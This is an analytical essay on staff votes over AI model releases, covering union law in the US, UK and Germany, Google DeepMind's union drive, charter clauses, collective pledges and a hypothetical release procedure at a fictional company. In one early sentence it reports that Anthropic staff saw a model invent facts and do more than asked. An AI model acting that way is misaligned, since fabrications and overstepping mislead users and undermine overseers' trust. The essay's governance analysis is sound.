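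Engineers who write less code may understand less of what they are asked to approve. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that in 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people about their use of AI. Some worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to write and criticise code. AI may also write part of the software that tests a new model, so voters would be relying on one model's work to judge the next.

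Automation could leave staff knowing less about how the company made a model but more about how it behaves. Employees who give a model work all day see it invent facts or do more than they asked, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. For a release decision, knowing how a model behaves may be more useful than knowing how each line of code works.

The effect on staff's bargaining power is more worrying. Lovely argues that AI researchers are now about as powerful as they will ever be, because companies cannot yet replace them. But the researchers are working to automate all AI research. If they succeed, companies will be able to replace their most expensive employees with computer chips, and those employees will lose their leverage before everyone else does. In spring 2026, he wrote that he expected this to happen after the end of that year, and he urged staff to use their power while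 they had it.

Members of the new union at Google DeepMind in Britain were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop making important improvements to products such as Gemini but keep making minor updates to avoid being noticed. Such a strike would achieve little if AI agents could make those improvements instead.

One reply to Lovely is that partial automation can make the remaining people more powerful. If AI does 80 percent of a project and only a few people can do the rest, those people can stop all of it. Anthropic's engineers told the company they were keeping most of the work that depended on design or "taste", although the boundary was moving as models improved. On this view, their power could keep rising until shortly before full automation and then fall very quickly.

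Fewer people would also hold the vote, and a company can afford to pay a small group generously. By Lovely's account, DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017. Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

Another reply is that strikes are only one source of influence. An employee whom the company could easily replace can still testify to a regulator or warn the public, if they still know what it is doing. Lovely doubts that staff could dissuade their employers from automating AI research even now, because that is what the companies want most. If he is right, the power he wants staff to use is already too weak to change the most important decision.

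A formal vote has an advantage here because it does not depend on anyone's ability to strike. Staff could win the right to vote while they are hard to replace and keep it afterwards. The company might then hire fewer voting staff, or none, so the rules would have to specify who votes when a handful of people supervise thousands of AI agents.

They would also need a way to enforce the promise. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a clause placing any human-level AI that DeepMind built under an independent ethics board. The board met in 2015 and, according to Lovely, never met again.

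## Legal routes to a binding staff vote, and a worked procedure

A staff vote on releases would be hardest to undo if the company wrote it into its charter and gave someone outside management the power to block changes to that provision. Unions are the more familiar route, but neither American nor British law requires an employer to bargain over whether to release a product. Staff could also promise, without needing anyone's permission, to stop work or resign together, but no court would enforce that promise.

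None of these routes is known to have given an AI company's staff a binding vote on a release.

| Route | What would bind the company | Who could undo it | Progress at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| American union contract | Courts and arbitrators enforce it | The company, once the contract expires | No known contract covers releases |
| British union agreement | Courts enforce it only if the text makes it legally binding | Either side, on the terms agreed | An application for a union ballot at Google DeepMind |
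| German works council or board seats | Statute | Parliament, though shareholders can already outvote staff on the board | None known on releases |
| Charter clause with a special share or trust | Company law | Whoever must approve a change to the charter | Anthropic has a trust and limited staff votes, neither known to cover releases |
| Joint pledge | Only the signatories' word | Each signatory | A proposal |

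### What an American union can demand

American companies must bargain with their employees' union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The leading case on business decisions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed its employees there. The Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects on those workers but not over the decision to end the contract. It reasoned that companies should have to bargain over such decisions only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

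The cleaners' union had no right to bargain over the decision, even though it ended their jobs. A model release seldom leads to job losses at the company, so a union there would have a weaker claim to bargain over it. The union could still demand talks about the effects on its members, such as night shifts spent monitoring the new model.

American law may give AI staff more say over a model that replaces them than over one that endangers other people. In 1964, the Court required a manufacturer to bargain before giving its maintenance workers' jobs to a contractor, and it later distinguished that case from the cleaners' case.

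A company can still agree to put a release vote in a union contract, and courts would enforce the clause. But the union could not lawfully hold up a deal on pay to get it, and the company could drop it when the contract expired. American employers may also permanently replace people who strike for better terms, as Bridgestone/Firestone did at Decatur, though that threat is weaker against researchers who are hard to replace.

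*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that only 3.7 percent of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs are unionised, compared with 10 percent elsewhere.

### How staff with real control can lose their union

If a union persuaded an AI company to give its engineers a veto over releases, the engineers might lose their legal right to a union.

Professors at Yeshiva University in New York voted for a union in the 1970s, but the university refused to bargain with it, arguing that all of them were managers or supervisors. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court judges agreed that the full-time professors were managers, whom American labour law does not protect. The professors decided which courses to offer, whom to admit and how to grade. The majority compared this to deciding what a factory makes, on what terms it sells and to whom.

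The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that runs union elections, had argued that the professors were exercising independent professional judgement, not acting for management. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, writing that their authority "in any other context unquestionably would be managerial". The same reasoning would probably apply to an engineer who votes on whether a model is safe enough to sell.

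Staff who have no control over releases can form a union, but their employer does not have to discuss releases with it. If they gain that control, they may lose the union and much of their legal protection against retaliation for organising, which would make it easier for the company to take the control back.

The Board later narrowed the exclusion. In a 2014 case about Pacific Lutheran University, it found that the teachers had too little managerial authority to lose their right to unionize (Fisher Phillips, *Faculty Can Unionize Absent Actual Managerial Control, NLRB Decides*, 2014). Because the Board looks at the authority people actually have, AI staff would be most likely to keep that right if executives routinely ignored their vote. A veto on a few dangerous models is also much narrower than the Yeshiva professors' control over teaching, and no court is known to have ruled on a similar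 veto.

This may be a bad time to ask the Board for a ruling. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*, from December 2026, says the Republican-led Board again has enough members to decide cases and may reconsider several precedents. Some Stanford student workers withdrew their petition because their case might have let the Board overturn the 2016 decision that gave such workers bargaining rights.

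Two other rules in American law affect the design of a staff vote. The first excludes supervisors from unions, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct others. Leading a research project does not automatically make someone a supervisor. The second forbids a company from setting up and controlling an employee committee that deals with pay or working conditions. A committee that dealt only with releases would probably be lawful, but it might not be if it started negotiating over workloads.

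### One union for several companies

An executive can answer a union's demand for caution by pointing out that a competitor will release a similar model anyway. Steinhorn (2026), in *Can “Superintelligence” Researcher Unions Decentralize AI Power?*, describes Scott Alexander's reply that unions at enough AI companies could coordinate a boycott of the work. Alexander also opposes campaigns for worried staff to stop work unilaterally, which fits this plan because unions need their members to stay on the payroll.

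Joint action raises antitrust questions. American law generally exempts employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, because otherwise any strike could count as an illegal agreement. The exemption is less certain if the purpose is to keep a product off the market. It probably would not cover a deal that executives of rival companies joined, and it may not protect independent contractors. In 1990 the Supreme Court treated a boycott by self-employed lawyers seeking higher fees as illegal price-fixing. Petitioning the government is much safer, so staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took little antitrust risk.

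The biggest disagreement is about what a union of AI staff would want. *Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers could use their scarce skills to demand a slower pace from several companies at once, and that unions have a long record of improving safety. One commenter replied that AI workers are not obviously more cautious than their bosses. Another had talked to people at AI companies and thought many might want to go at least as fast as their leaders, because they are excited about the technology or own shares. A similar reply appears under *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*.

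*Unions for AI safety?* argues that the right comparison is between management alone and management that has to bargain with a union. The second would probably be more cautious, even if the union's members were no more cautious than management. This is true if the union can only refuse releases, but a union could also push for earlier ones. If its members held valuable shares, it might accept weaker safeguards in return for an earlier launch. A contract could avoid this by giving staff the power to object to a release but not to demand one.

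### Google DeepMind's union drive

Google DeepMind's London staff appear to have come closest to a recognised union at a leading AI company. In May 2026, 98 percent of votes in a members' ballot backed seeking recognition, according to the Communication Workers Union. Despite its headline, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only people who already belonged to that union could vote, so the result does not show how many of the roughly 1,000 staff involved wanted a union.

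The workers asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They also wanted the company to restore its pledge not to build AI for weapons, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher hoped a union could lead to a place in reviews of model deployments or on Alphabet's board, which is the closest the campaign has come to asking for a say in releases.

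Google declined on May 20 to recognise the unions "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly. A union officer complained that management had treated them as a box-ticking exercise and left them to its personnel department. Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

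On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles disputes over union recognition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, they asked the Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot whose result Google would have to respect. Organisers expected the vote within months, but in early December no date was known.

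The Committee may first have to decide which staff the union would represent. In another British case, Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation's staff and their formal employer could not agree on managers' place in the bargaining unit. The Committee scheduled a hearing on that question alone for October 29 and expected to decide by November 20.

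DeepMind's office has about 1,200 people by Steinhorn's count, and the unions need more votes for recognition than against it. If half the office voted, 301 people, about a quarter of the staff, could win recognition. The organisers hope for a higher turnout, which would make it harder for Google to dismiss them as a minority.

Even a large victory would not give staff a vote on releases. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal position is that employees can negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. This is largely right about what the law compels, because compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays. Google is free to agree to discuss more. But British courts presume that a union agreement is not legally binding unless it says in writing that it is, so staff would need the agreement to include that statement as well as the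 release clause.

A strike over releases would also be risky in Britain. The law protects strikes only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, duties or working conditions, and it bars sympathy strikes at other employers. A right to refuse an assignment could plausibly count as a matter of duties. If enough engineers used that right to refuse work on the same model, they could delay it without having won a vote on its release.

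The campaign may already have had smaller effects. Sofia Liguori, a researcher and union supporter, resigned over military contracts and published a DeepMind employment agreement that banned staff from criticising the company for life. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the organisers, reports that DeepMind is considering amending such clauses. Amending them would help staff warn the public about a release, although the union drive would not be the only cause of the change.

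Google has also agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a change in the law, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). The agreement does not give Prospect a right to bargain.

### What German law would add

German employees' rights are set by statute, so executives cannot withdraw them by changing a policy. But these rights cover releases only indirectly. A works council can refuse consent on matters such as overtime or software that monitors employees. It has a right to be told what the company plans to produce, but it cannot veto those plans. A council could refuse the overtime needed for a rushed launch, which might delay the launch by a few weeks and lead to a serious discussion.

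Employees hold half the seats on the supervisory boards of German companies with more than 2,000 staff. The shareholders' side can choose the chair, who casts a second vote if the board ties twice.

A German company's supervisory board can require management to get its approval for certain kinds of decision, and an AI company's board could include the release of dangerous models. If the board refused a release, management could appeal to the shareholders, who could overrule the board with three-quarters of the votes cast, even if staff representatives had backed the refusal. The leading American companies also make their release decisions outside Germany, so a works council in a Munich office would have little influence over them. Staff board seats have had only small measured effects, which gives little reason to move headquarters to Germany.

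### Charters, special shares and trusts

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Under Delaware law, directors run a company unless its charter provides otherwise, so a charter could forbid a release until staff had voted. A court could order executives to obey the charter.

To change a charter, the board normally proposes an amendment and shareholders approve it. At Anthropic, the founders have a narrow majority in most shareholder votes, so the survival of a clause protected only by these rules would largely depend on them. The charter could also require any change to the clause to have the consent of an independent trust or the holders of a separate class of staff stock. A staff vote protected this way would be far more secure than one promised in a safety framework.

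The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends several ways to make AI companies more democratic. Committees of workers could take over some decisions that managers now make. An outside organisation could hold a "golden share", which would let it stop the company if the company violated its mission in specified ways. A company could also belong to a permanent trust, as the clothing company Patagonia does.

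The proposal's best example of staff power is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that went public in 2021 with employee stock carrying ten votes per share. According to the proposal, Ginkgo's employees are expected to gain control of the board over time. But electing directors gives employees only indirect influence over products. Employees also vote by share rather than having one vote each, so those with the most stock have the most influence.

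Schneider, Siddarth and Stein, who wrote the proposal, warn that employees may lack necessary information and cannot be relied on to serve the public when large financial rewards are at stake. They therefore want members of the public to have a role too, for instance on a council with a board seat. This partly answers the objection that a staff vote excludes the people a model might harm. Separate juries of experts would judge how serious a test result is.

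The powers that company law grants are only effective if people can use them successfully. The proposal cites Etsy, an online marketplace that abandoned its plan to become a public-benefit corporation after pressure from investors. OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they could not make his dismissal last.

### Promising to stop together

*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a conditional pledge. Researchers would promise to stop improving AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers at all the leading companies promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each company without naming the companies.

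The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed to halt work on "mirror life", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. The first step would be a survey of what conditions researchers would accept. Even if the pledge never took effect, thousands of signatures would be stronger evidence of concern than an open letter, because the signatories would have agreed to a sacrifice.

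There are serious practical problems. The website would have to confirm that signatories worked at the companies, and the post's author knows of no risk-free way to check a work email address. Foreign researchers on American work visas might have only 60 days to find a new sponsor if their employer fired them. Researchers in China could face consequences beyond losing a job. One commenter estimated that less careful companies were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need their staff to take part as well.

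The pledge would also be unsuitable for most releases, because a researcher might stop work to prevent a catastrophe but would hardly do so over a model's bad legal advice. Staff could instead agree to resign if their own company crossed a specific red line, such as releasing a model that had failed its biological weapons tests. Executives would then have a reason to stop just short of the line. Anyone who resigned would lose their influence inside the company, and usually their unvested shares.

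A public resignation can still draw attention to AI risk. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after Coxon left Anthropic, helped by chief executives' own calls for a slowdown. But the resignation gave the remaining employees no more formal power.

### A release vote at a fictional company

Alder, a hypothetical Delaware company, builds general-purpose models. Its charter requires a staff vote before any model above certain danger levels reaches more than 1,000 people outside the company. A separate trust with no financial interest in Alder must consent to any change in this rule and can ask a court to enforce the rule.

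**Electorate.** Anyone who has spent at least 40 hours building, testing or using the model in the past three months is eligible to vote, except executives and people who decide other voters' pay. This includes contractors, because many know the model's faults well and few own shares. An outside firm picks 20 voters by lot from the roughly 500 people eligible. A cohort this small can study the evidence during working hours, and the random draw prevents executives from knowing in advance whom to lobby.

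A lottery can leave out the people who know about a problem. If five of the 500 have seen a dangerous fault, there is only a 19 percent chance that any of them will be picked. Alder therefore lets anyone send the panel a warning, anonymously if they prefer.

All 20 voters can use the model. Half first read the company's test report, and the other half first read a report from outside testers who chose their own tests. Each voter writes down a probability of serious harm before the halves swap reports, so that one misleading report does not shape everyone's first opinion. An independent biologist reads the details about biological weapons and answers questions, so that the voters do not see instructions for making them.

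**Question.** Voters decide whether releasing the model with its planned safeguards would add more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm. Nobody can estimate so small a probability accurately, but a stated standard gives voters a shared basis for argument. Because only added risk counts, voters also have to consider what rivals' models already make possible.

**Ballot.** Voting is secret, and the outside firm counts the votes. It reports the total and the reasons without names. Managers may not question objectors and ask for a recount. If fewer than 18 people vote, the model stays on hold until substitutes have read the evidence and voted.

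| Result | What happens |
|---|---|
| No objections | Executives may release the model |
| 1 or 2 objections | Executives must answer them in writing before a release |
| 3 or more objections | A hold of ten working days while an outside reviewer examines them |
| The reviewer finds an objection serious | A hold of up to 90 days |
| The reviewer finds none serious | The panel votes again, and 11 objections impose the 90-day hold |

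Three objections start a review because, in the earlier example with 20 reviewers, that threshold caught most unsafe models without stopping many safe ones. Two objections are enough if Alder plans to publish the model's weights. The company can end a 90-day hold early only if it changes the model or its safeguards and a new panel approves the release. After 90 days, it can resubmit the same model, but it still needs a new vote. Executives can always hold a model that the panel has approved.

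**Time limit.** The panel has twelve working days, so an undisputed release takes less than three weeks. Executives may deploy an urgent security fix to an existing model at once, but the panel reviews it afterwards.

**Protection.** For two years after an employee serves, Alder can dismiss them only if an outside arbitrator agrees. During that time, an outside auditor checks their pay, promotions and assignments. Contractors get a year's guaranteed work. Voters may consult specialists named in the rules in confidence, and may take a warning to a regulator. Too many people would refuse to serve if they could not sell their shares for years afterwards, so Alder has no such ban. Voters therefore still have a financial interest in the release.

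**Records.** Before the ballot, executives seal their own decision and risk estimate. The outside firm keeps these with the panel's estimates, votes and reasons. After two years, someone independent compares them with what happened. Disasters are too rare to test the estimates, but the comparison could use more common problems, such as whether users got past the safeguards within a month. Over 20 or 30 releases, Alder would begin to learn whether its staff judged those problems better than its executives did.

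### How the procedure fails under pressure

Suppose Alder has finished a model called Heron. A rival has just launched a similar model, Alder has four months of cash left, and investors will provide $3 billion only if Heron is on sale by the end of the quarter.

Executives might first try to avoid the vote by calling the launch a "research preview". This would fail because the vote requirement in Alder's charter depends on the number of outside users, whatever the company calls the launch. They might then use Heron only inside the company, which the charter does not cover, although Heron could still cause harm there.

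The panel votes, and four people object. All four mention a fault that only one team had seen. Two members of that team are on the panel, so their manager can make a good guess at how they voted, even though the ballot is secret. The auditor may later notice a withheld promotion, but it cannot stop colleagues from shunning someone they blame for risking their jobs.

The outside reviewer now has ten days. Alder supplies incomplete logs, and the reviewer cannot tell whether the fault is dangerous. Treating uncertainty as a reason to release would reward the company for supplying poor evidence, but always treating it as a reason to hold would mean that any vague objection could delay the release by 90 days. Alder should treat an objection as serious whenever the company has withheld something the reviewer asked for, and otherwise let the panel decide. This rule doesn't settle disputes over whether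 the missing logs ever existed.

Suppose the reviewer accepts the company's explanation, and the panel votes again. By now everyone has heard about the investors' deadline. Nine people object, two short of the number needed, and Heron goes on sale. If Heron is unsafe, the procedure has failed even though everybody followed the rules. Two people may have changed their votes because they feared losing their jobs, and nobody will be able to tell.

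If two more people had objected, the danger would have come from the rest of the staff. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that employees angered by a pause may break it or leave to speed up a competitor's work, which gives companies a reason never to pause. If 300 of Alder's researchers threatened to join the rival, the trust would have to choose between consenting to a one-time exemption and risking the company's collapse. If Alder went bankrupt, a buyer might acquire Heron without being bound by Alder's charter. And if Heron had been safe, the hold would have ruined a company without preventing any harm.

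The pressure comes from promises Alder made before the panel met, so better voting rules would not remove it. Alder could negotiate investor deadlines that pause during a hold, keep enough cash in reserve to survive 90 days without new revenue, and continue paying the Heron team its usual bonuses during a hold. Investors would charge for such terms, and the best time to ask for them is before anyone knows which model the panel will stop.
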